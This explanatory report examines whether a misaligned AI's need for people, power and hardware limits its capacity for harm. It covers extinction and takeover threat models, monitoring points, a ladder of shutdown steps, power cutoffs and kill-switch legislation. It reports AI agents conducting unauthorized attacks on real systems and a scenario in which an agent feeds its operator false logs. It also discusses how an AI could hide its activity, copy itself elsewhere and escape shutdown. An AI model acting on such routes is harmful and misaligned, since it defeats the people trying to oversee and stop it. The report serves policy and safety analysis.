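The argument that dependence on people and machines limits a misaligned AI is most convincing when the AI runs in a single building. The operator can cut the power. If technicians instead stopped coming to the site, it could overheat within hours of a cooling fault, and even with good luck its machines would fail over the next few years.

The argument that dependence limits a misaligned AI is less convincing once other people rely on the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that planning to switch a system off assumes that people spot the danger in time, that they can trace it to machines within their reach, and that stopping those machines doesn't create a greater hazard. If a hospital, a bank and a grid operator all used the same model, the AI would still need people for upkeep, but its operator might hesitate to use its legal right to switch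 the model off because people would depend on it too.

Losing upkeep also wouldn't undo harm the AI had already done, and the prospect of losing it wouldn't deter an AI that didn't care whether it kept running.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 three researchers at RAND tested the argument against the most extreme harm, human extinction. One of them, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by examining three dangers that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

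They counted only the death of everyone, and did not count a global catastrophe or societal collapse that left survivors. They also asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether one would try.

Their answer was that causing extinction would be immensely hard, but that they couldn't exclude it. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need all of the following, and would fail if it lacked any one of them:

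- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Apart from the aim, these requirements all concern dependence. The AI would depend on physical control and human help to act, and it could carry on without people only if it no longer depended on them for upkeep. The last two requirements also conflict, because the AI would need human helpers at first but would have to replace them before it lost them. Present systems couldn't do this. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the researchers' view that, if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

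Vermeer thinks this protection may not last, because someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to. But he opposes halting AI development, since people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research, much of which would be worth doing even if AI posed no threat of extinction.

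### What critics of the study say

Critics object that the study covers three dangers and gives no reason why a future AI would keep to them. They also say that predicting what something much smarter than you will do is unreliable. These objections are a fair reason to put less weight on the study's reassuring findings. It is hard to conclude more from them, because nobody can test the claim that an AI would think of something no person has thought of.

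They also complain that the study assumes an AI would need capable robots when it could hire people. That seems to be a misreading because, according to The Sociable's summary, either robots or human assistance would meet RAND's requirement.

Their best objection is that extinction is the wrong test. Conquerors rarely kill everybody. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. An AI that took control in this way wouldn't have to be able to survive without people at first, because it could have them build whatever it still needed.

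This is right, so RAND's finding gives little comfort about a takeover. It doesn't make the finding wrong, because RAND asked only about extinction and left the possibility open. The Dutch example also supports the other side a little. Few people died in Rotterdam compared with the population, but a German army was already in the country, and an AI would need something that could do that army's job.

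### Karnofsky's case for AIs without bodies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could win such a conflict even if they had no bodies and were no smarter than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined an AI that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, he calculated from Ajeya Cotra's estimates that whoever trained this AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

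That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky asks readers to picture a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so about AIs too.

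Comparing the AIs to hundreds of millions of capable workers on another planet works well for influence, since they could write to a great many people and look for weaknesses in a great many systems. The comparison works less well for upkeep, because people on another planet would have their own farms and power plants, while the AIs would rely on power plants on Earth staffed by human electricians. Running more copies wouldn't add physical labor either, because all the copies would have to share the world's existing couriers, technicians and robots.

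Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to unplug the servers would make things harder for the AIs. He expects the AIs to get around this with help from human allies or by hiding what they were doing, but he says this part is speculative. He also assumes that the AIs would work together against people, because his essay is about what would happen if they did. He leaves why they would to other essays.

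He guesses that there would be some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win.

He expects people to spread AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to let them operate large numbers of robots and weapons. This assumption may be the most important part of his case. If it holds, the AIs wouldn't have to acquire most of their actuators, because their owners would have connected them already.

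### Ruling people whose work it needs

Cotra thinks AI systems might take over while they still need people for physical work. Many rulers in history have depended on the people they ruled, even though it seems intuitive that whoever does the work has the power.

For more than four years, Dutch civil servants kept the administration of the occupied Netherlands going under German control, and Dutch railway workers ran its trains. The railway workers could have stopped the trains on any day of the occupation, but did not do so until September 1944, when the Dutch government in exile called a strike and the Allied armies were close. About 30,000 of them stopped work. Germany brought in its own railway staff to run military trains and blocked food shipments for a time, and around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter.

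The workers had real power, but to use it they needed a signal that everyone would follow, some hope of winning, and a willingness to suffer retaliation. An AI that still depended on millions of people would have to prevent that combination from arising, as the occupiers did for four years. This would be harder for the AI in one respect, because Germany could send replacement railwaymen, whereas an AI without capable robots could send only other people, who could also refuse.

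How long such an arrangement could last would depend a lot on whether people or machines enforced it. Human enforcers could change sides, so using machines instead would deprive the workers of their most plausible allies and let the AI hold on to power with far less cooperation.

### When people hand over the actuators themselves

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the world through a long series of decisions that each looked sensible, without any AI plotting against them. The argument that dependence limits a misaligned AI assumes that the AI has a goal and that people would resist if they knew about it, and neither has to be true.

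Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies and governments serve people reasonably well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems can't function without people. For example, you can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and you have earned money to pay for it. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, about 60% of US output went to pay for labor, a share that had been fairly stable for over a century.

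Governments depend on people in the same way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't ignore everyone. Security forces are an especially important check because their members can refuse orders and may stage a coup if the government harms their families. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as a hint of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Such states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics.

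AI could gradually remove this dependence. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its command posts may fear one that has replaced them with AI. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to do, which would make it harder to return the work to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence the laws and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them.

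People could not be relied on to notice and refuse if they were willingly handing control of warehouses and police drones to AI, because there would be no secret to discover. The AI's dependence on people would still protect them while it lasted, but they would be ending it themselves. A misaligned AI could also benefit from this without having caused it.

Owners can change their minds and cancel a contract, and voters can elect someone who promises to bring back human judges. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. They think the test is whether people could still reverse it in practice, which takes working alternatives and people who remember how to use them. A water company that has kept its manual valves but dismissed everyone who knew how to operate them would fail this test, even though it has formally given up nothing.

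Physical work may also slow the process. A bank can hand its loan decisions to a model far more quickly than a city can replace its plumbers. For a while, people might lose much of their influence over decisions and still do most of the physical work, as workers do in Cotra's scenario. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome, though they don't claim it is certain. They also write that aligning individual AI systems with their developers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

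### New technology that bypasses today's machines

Every premise of the reassuring argument is about the machines and workers that exist now. The older case for worrying about AI, which Karnofsky summarizes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a system vastly more intelligent than people could overcome them by inventing weapons or manufacturing methods that are cheap, quick to build and unlike anything people know how to defend against. Cotra's idea of partly biological machines that copy themselves is another example of such technology. An AI that had it wouldn't need a chip plant in Taiwan or thousands of cooperative technicians.

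Sceptics answer that thinking is only part of invention. A design for a new machine or material depends on facts that nobody has measured yet, so someone has to build it, watch it fail and try again. This takes equipment, materials and time, and somebody may notice. Lee guessed that it might take decades.

In GPT-5's work at Ginkgo's laboratory, six rounds of experiments needed at least six days of waiting for the plates, however fast the model could think. The whole project took six months, including many jobs that people did by hand, which better automation could presumably shorten. The sceptics are right that experiments set a minimum time, but here it was a small fraction of the total. The minimum could be far longer for a self-copying machine, which would have to work outside a carefully controlled plate.

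An AI would also have to build its first new machines with existing ones. Until it finished, it would depend on laboratories, suppliers and staff as much as any other customer does. They would have a chance to notice what it was doing during that period, but might have none afterward.

### Which dependencies each kind of harm involves

A threat model states what could cause a harm, how it could happen, what it would require, and what would stop it. The requirements differ so much between harms that a single answer to whether dependence on people and machines limits a misaligned AI would be misleading.

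*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it involves widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The table uses this standard for mass harm. Its last two rows follow Sienicki and Sienicki in separating extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but can never regain meaningful influence over their future.

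| Harm | Dependence for action | Dependence for upkeep | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local damage | One suitable actuator, perhaps only once | The AI's hardware has to run until it has sent the instruction | The few people involved would have to miss the problem or go along with it |
| Mass harm | Actuators with very wide reach, or a great many of them | Power, cooling and repairs have to last until nobody can stop the harm | Those who could stop it in time would have to fail to, or choose not to |
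| Lasting takeover | Enough actuators, for as long as it lasts, to keep people from regaining control | Upkeep has to continue indefinitely, but people can still provide it | Many would have to keep working, whether willingly, under threat or without realizing |
| Extinction | Actuators that could affect people everywhere, including survivors in remote places | The AI has to keep going without people until the end, and indefinitely if it is to outlive them | Some would probably have to help at first, and the AI would then have to manage without them |

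Dependence on people and machines limits a misaligned AI least if it tries to cause local damage. Each obstacle is small, and the damage would remain even if the AI lost everything the next day. Dependence limits the AI most if it tries to cause human extinction, because it would have to replace the whole system that keeps it running.

A lasting takeover depends on whether people could collectively withdraw their work. That depends on politics as much as on robots, so counting machines won't settle it. The table's rows aren't stages, because gradual disempowerment could end in the third row without passing through the first two.

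Sienicki and Sienicki also include a category for the irreversible collapse of civilization, in which some people survive but can never rebuild. An AI that caused such a collapse would probably stop running too, because the collapse would also destroy the power grid and the chip plants. The AI's need for upkeep would then prevent it from benefiting, but wouldn't protect anyone else.

A table like this is biased toward risks that involve a threat actor. Chin notes that the term "threat modeling" implies such an actor, while some AI risks have no clear one. An analyst who looks only for an AI that is trying to acquire actuators will miss the case in which everyone involved is only trying to cut costs.

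### How large experts think the risk is now

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed to escape human control, but not at levels that would let them escape. They wrote that an AI would also need a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They reported that experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think extinction is plausible, while others believe that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch it.

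Part of that assessment is already out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Within months, Claude models kept up unauthorized attacks on real systems for many hours at a time.

Anthropic has also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating with eight main claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. These claims do not include that a misaligned model would lack actuators.

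Outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

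This kind of reassurance becomes outdated as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Some experts are much more worried. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes a researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* and thinks it could be more likely than not that people lose all power and go extinct. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects other estimates of the chance of disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy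 says 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, considers disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These numbers are estimates, and Hinton himself calls such estimates wild guesses. Some people mean only extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. These outcomes have quite different requirements, so two experts could agree about every dependency in the table and still give very different numbers.

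Cotra and Lee both estimate that even if an AI took over within three years, it would probably still be unable to maintain itself without people. It would therefore have to keep electricians, drivers and chip engineers at work.

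## Where monitoring and intervention are plausible

An AI's dependence on an actuator protects people only if someone in charge of the actuator notices a problem and acts. How likely that is varies a lot between a parcel depot, a DNA supplier and the power line to a data center. Five questions help to compare such points:

- How many routes to a physical effect pass through it?
- How few parties run it?
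- How visible is misuse there?
- How fast can someone close it?
- What does closing it cost everybody else?

Interventions with wide coverage usually do a lot of harm to bystanders. A card network is involved in nearly every purchase, but shutting it down would leave millions of people unable to buy groceries. Blocking a single customer would do far less harm, but that customer has to be identified first.

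| Point | Routes through it | Who runs it | Visibility of misuse | Speed of closing | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nearly every physical task | Millions of workers, many platforms and employers | Low for a single errand, higher for a regular employee | A platform can remove a listing at once, but nobody can close the whole class | Small for one listing |
| Payments | Nearly everything for sale | A few card networks, but many banks and several digital currencies | Low, since a bank sees the amount and the parties but not the purpose | Fast once a victim complains | Small for one account; the 2018 Visa fault stopped 5.2 million payments |
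| Laboratories | Only work that needs experiments or custom materials | A handful of commercial cloud labs, but more than 700 DNA providers | High, since staff need to know what an experiment involves | Before the work starts | Delays to legitimate research |
| Control systems | Power, water and factory equipment | About 150,000 public water systems in the US alone | Physical effects are obvious, intruders often aren't | Physical safeguards act at once; manual recovery takes hours or longer | The service may stop |
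| Robots | Few tasks so far | Usually one company per fleet | High in public places | Fast if the robots still accept commands | Stranded passengers and blocked streets |
| Data center | Every route, while the AI runs there | Few leading developers, but many sites that could run a copy | Computing records show how much, rarely why | Fast if the operator is willing, slow if it isn't | Everyone who relies on the same model or building |

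None of these points does well on all five questions. Laboratories are the best place to recognize a harmful purpose, but an AI that only needs to hire a driver would not use one. Monitoring at the data center would cover every case, but the operator may see little more than that the chips are in use.

Visibility also depends on how an AI gives its instructions. Zhu and Cai point out that a structured request to a service names the operation and its details, so the service can check who is asking, refuse a request that breaks a rule and keep a record. Those checks are harder when an AI clicks through screens made for people. In research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai also found more convincing evidence of new ways for AI to act than of ways to verify its work or recover from its mistakes.

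### One harmful order in 100,000

Suppose a supplier gets 100,000 orders, one of which is harmful. Its screening software catches 95% of harmful orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are assumptions, because nobody knows the true rate of harmful orders. The software will flag about 1,000 harmless orders, and there is a 95% chance that it will also flag the harmful one. The probability that a flagged order is harmful is therefore

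(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 99,999) ≈ 0.00095,

or about one in a thousand, even though the software sounds very accurate.

If the supplier blocked every flagged order automatically, it would turn away about 1,000 honest customers and would still miss the harmful order one time in twenty. If each wrongful refusal costs $200 in delays and lost business, stopping one harmful order would cost about $210,000 on average. That is cheap if the order could have started an epidemic, but far too much if it could only have led to a stolen password. Pausing an order until the customer answers a question costs less than refusing it.

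Human review would reduce the number of wrongful refusals, but at 15 minutes each, a thousand flags would take one person about six weeks. If the reviewer recognizes a harmful order 90% of the time and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones, the supplier would turn away about ten honest customers instead of a thousand, but the chance of stopping the harmful order would fall from 95% to about 86%. It might fall further in practice, because a reviewer who has read 900 innocent explanations will tend to assume the next one is innocent too.

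The same software would work much better where abuse is common. In the February data from RentAHuman, 51 of 303 listings were abusive. At the same error rates, the software would flag about 48 of them and two or three harmless ones, so a platform could reasonably hide flagged listings until someone appealed. For rare and severe harms, a supplier would gain more from reducing false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged only one harmless order in 10,000, about one flag in twelve would be correct.

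### What a data center's records can reveal

An AI has to run on a computer somewhere, whatever actuator it uses. A data center operator can record which account uses which chips, for how long, and how much data goes in and out.

Such records are most useful for detecting the training of a large new model, which keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. EU law also requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but not what the computers were working on.

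Running a trained model takes much less hardware than training it. If one copy fits on a server with eight GPUs, it uses 0.008% of a 100,000-GPU cluster. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), explains that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to see than those that could have trained it.

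Cloud providers could also check who their customers are, as banks do. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), a rule proposed by the US Department of Commerce in January 2024 would require American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report on the use of their services for training large AI models.

*Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, compares the requirements to those in finance and calls them potentially burdensome. It adds that the rule defines cloud services broadly enough to include looking up internet addresses. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI policy, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

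The rule wouldn't affect an AI that used a willing American's account. It also wouldn't help with an AI still on its developer's servers, because the developer is a legitimate customer. Customer screening matters more once an AI has escaped and needs somewhere else to run. Identity checks were still an obstacle for the models the AI Security Institute tested in 2025, though newer models may handle them better.

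### Switching off the model

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an AI that has escaped control as a ladder. Each step is more drastic than the one before, and each can fail:

1. The developer or deployer detects the problem. The AI may be hiding its activity, or nobody may be watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider revokes its credentials and disconnects it from the network. It may have accounts that nobody knows about.
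3. The developer shuts the model down. Copies may be running on machines that the developer doesn't control.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. Authorities make network companies cut the facility off. They would have to reach many companies, and one missed connection could be enough.
6. A utility cuts the power. The facility may have backup power, or the AI may be using computers abroad.

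Where developers and operators cooperate, the early steps need no new law. Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) notes that AI companies can already build tools to shut down their own services or cut off individual users. In 2026 the US Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In that dispute, however, the company was cooperative and the models weren't resisting.

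Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security a standing power to order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to keep the ability to stop these systems. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system offered to others is covered only if it also earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

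The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it, a July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing.

A shutdown would also have left much work to do. According to the Center for Data Innovation, OpenAI took four days to publicly link the activity to its own systems, and it still had to revoke credentials, rebuild infrastructure and quarantine model weights. The center, which opposes a mandatory kill switch, adds that hackers would try to seize the switch or forge a shutdown order, and that the developer of an openly downloadable model may have no way to stop other people's copies.

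These are good reasons to protect the mechanism and to do more than build a switch, but a switch could still be useful. OpenAI's agents were running on its own systems, where stopping them could have prevented further break-ins. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Bill Gates thinks policymakers should require monitoring instead of a switch, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and avoid shutdown. Officials would also need monitoring to know when to use a switch. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would give the order, what exactly they would shut off and when they would be justified.

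### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI escaped control in the United States tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough, though people often treat shutting off the power as the last line of defense.

The case considered here is a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify. In a civilizational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles to intervening. Suppose a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data center. The agent breaks into several hundred organizations while giving the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over it, and nobody has a full list of the accounts it has created. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order to the data center, which takes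 time.

Cutting the grid connection is a weak safeguard because data centers have their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost the grid. Data centers can also leave the grid very quickly without anyone ordering them to. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026, data centers served by PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, dropped three gigawatts of demand within seconds.

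The government's existing emergency powers have mostly been used to save electricity for others. During a heatwave in July, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order allows large customers to be moved to backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both measures take data centers off the grid but leave the computers on.

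A site might have enough generator fuel to run for a day or more without grid power. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can move to other computers faster than people can find it and order a shutdown. A shutdown could also disrupt other services in the same building, such as a hospital's records. Officials would need to know beforehand which services a site supports and how to keep the essential ones running elsewhere.

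### If the AI has already spread worldwide

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a much worse case, in which copies of a dangerous AI are running worldwide and threaten people on a large scale. It examines three drastic responses that the United States might be able to attempt alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better whenever people can identify the target.

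| Option | Feasibility | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Very uncertain, because buildings and protective equipment shield electronics to an unknown degree | Severe damage to power and other infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the global internet | Very difficult, and unlikely to be complete | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services |
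| Releasing specialized AI tools to compete with the rogue AI or remove it | Speculative | The tools could themselves escape control |

Vermeer concludes that existing technical options are unlikely to be reliable or effective, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis matters most. An AI that could cope without people might gain an advantage if its opponents wrecked their own power and communications. An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would still have to remove every copy without the internet to coordinate them.

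Participants in RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue agents also judged current response capabilities insufficient. Vermeer's study was preliminary and covered only three options, so it doesn't rule out better ones. Still, it strongly supports acting while the AI is in a few known buildings.

### When each company sees one harmless step

A bank might see a payment to a laboratory, the laboratory might see a routine test, and a courier might see an ordinary box. None of them has a reason to object. Someone who saw all three steps might not have one either, but sometimes the combination would give them a reason to ask questions.

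Sharing warnings can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose three companies deal with the same 100,000 customers, one of whom is harmful, and each company's screen has the same error rates as before. If the screens' errors are independent, all three will flag the harmful customer about 86% of the time, and there is only about a 10% chance that all three will flag the same honest customer. A customer flagged by all three would therefore be harmful about nine times in ten.

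Real mistakes aren't independent, because a new customer with a foreign address and an unusual business might look odd to all three companies. The calculation also assumes that each step looks somewhat suspicious. If every step looks harmless, the companies would have to compare full records instead of warnings. They would also need to know that they were dealing with the same customer, which is difficult if an AI uses several accounts.

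The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, could help with monitoring and intervention. According to Giella, it would direct NIST to write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access. A developer already has a more complete view of its own model, because every step the agent takes goes through the developer's servers. Anthropic searched its own transcripts after its models had attacked real systems. Such searches work only if the AI is still on servers where somebody keeps transcripts.

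Those transcripts can include medical questions, business plans and private messages, and payment records are also revealing. In 2020, five Dutch banks set up a joint company to look for money laundering across their customers' transactions, including patterns that no single bank could see. When the government proposed a law to expand such monitoring, the Dutch privacy regulator warned in 2022 that it would make mass surveillance possible. The banks wound down the joint monitoring in 2024 after new EU rules restricted it.

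A company can limit the harm to privacy by sharing only a warning about a specific customer, keeping it for a short time and letting the customer challenge it. The law already protects American banks from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering, but doesn't require them to share it. In 2025, several leading AI developers agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Pooling everyone's records would catch more, but it would also create a database that a misaligned AI, or anyone else who broke in, could use to find people to pressure.

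### Keeping some upkeep in human hands

People could also keep an AI dependent on human workers by keeping robots and software out of a few essential data-center tasks, perhaps restarting the cooling plant and refueling the generators. These tasks would need to come up often enough that a refusal would soon matter, and to require several people so that an AI couldn't get by with one helper. The workers would also need the authority to refuse and a way to check their orders with someone outside the building.

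In a personal blog post, *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) suggests putting simple mechanical circuit breakers with no internet connection on the power inputs of important equipment. They would trip automatically in an emergency. An AI couldn't hack them over the internet, but somebody would have to decide what counts as an emergency, and a false alarm could cut off many people.

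The main objection to reserving work for people is the commercial pressure to automate that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), finds that American infrastructure operators are already adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

Wages may not be the biggest part of that pressure, though. A data center that kept seven people on site around the clock would need about 35 employees. At $150,000 each, they would cost $5.25 million a year, less than 0.2% of the price of 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each. Slow repairs could matter more. A technician may take days to get to a faulty link, and an owner whose robots could fix it in minutes would lose valuable computing time by waiting. A rule that reserved only rare, critical tasks for people would avoid most of this loss.

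Laws have protected human jobs from automation before. Oregon kept most drivers from pumping their own gas for 72 years, until 2023. But an AI company could avoid such a law more easily than a gas station could, because it can often use a data center in another state or country. The rule would work best if the main countries with data centers adopted it together.

Even a law that reserved some data-center tasks for humans would only delay an AI that had taken control, because the AI could ignore the law and bring in robots if capable ones existed. Until it did, it would still need the human workers. Reserving tasks for them would be most useful alongside an emergency plan that specified when they should stop work.

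### What is law, voluntary or proposed

As of December 2026, governments regulate some of these points, but much of the protection depends on companies' own choices.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Identity checks at banks | Law |
| Notifying the EU about the largest AI models | Law |
| Reporting critical AI safety incidents to California | Law since January 2026, for large developers |
| Suspending driverless cars | Law in California; companies also have their own remote controls |
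| Screening DNA orders | A US condition of federal research funding, in full force from October 2027; a wider requirement is proposed |
| Sharing warnings between AI developers | Voluntary |
| Reviewing experiments at cloud labs and screening jobs on labor platforms | Mostly voluntary |
| Following official advice on AI in industrial plants | Voluntary |
| Checking foreign customers of US cloud providers | Proposed in 2024 |
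| Standing federal power to order an AI shutdown | Proposed |
| National standards for tracing AI agents | Proposed |
| Reserving data-center upkeep for people | An idea, with no law behind it |

A second shutdown bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, failed in the Senate in September. That month California's governor ordered his administration to recommend further safety measures, including a kill switch.

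Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current term ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control and where he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat. Colgan and colleagues consider the current proposals insufficient in any case, because these focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

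Congress might also weaken state rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new audit, risk transparency and incident reporting obligations on AI developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave more protective state laws in place, but she had not published the text by late November.
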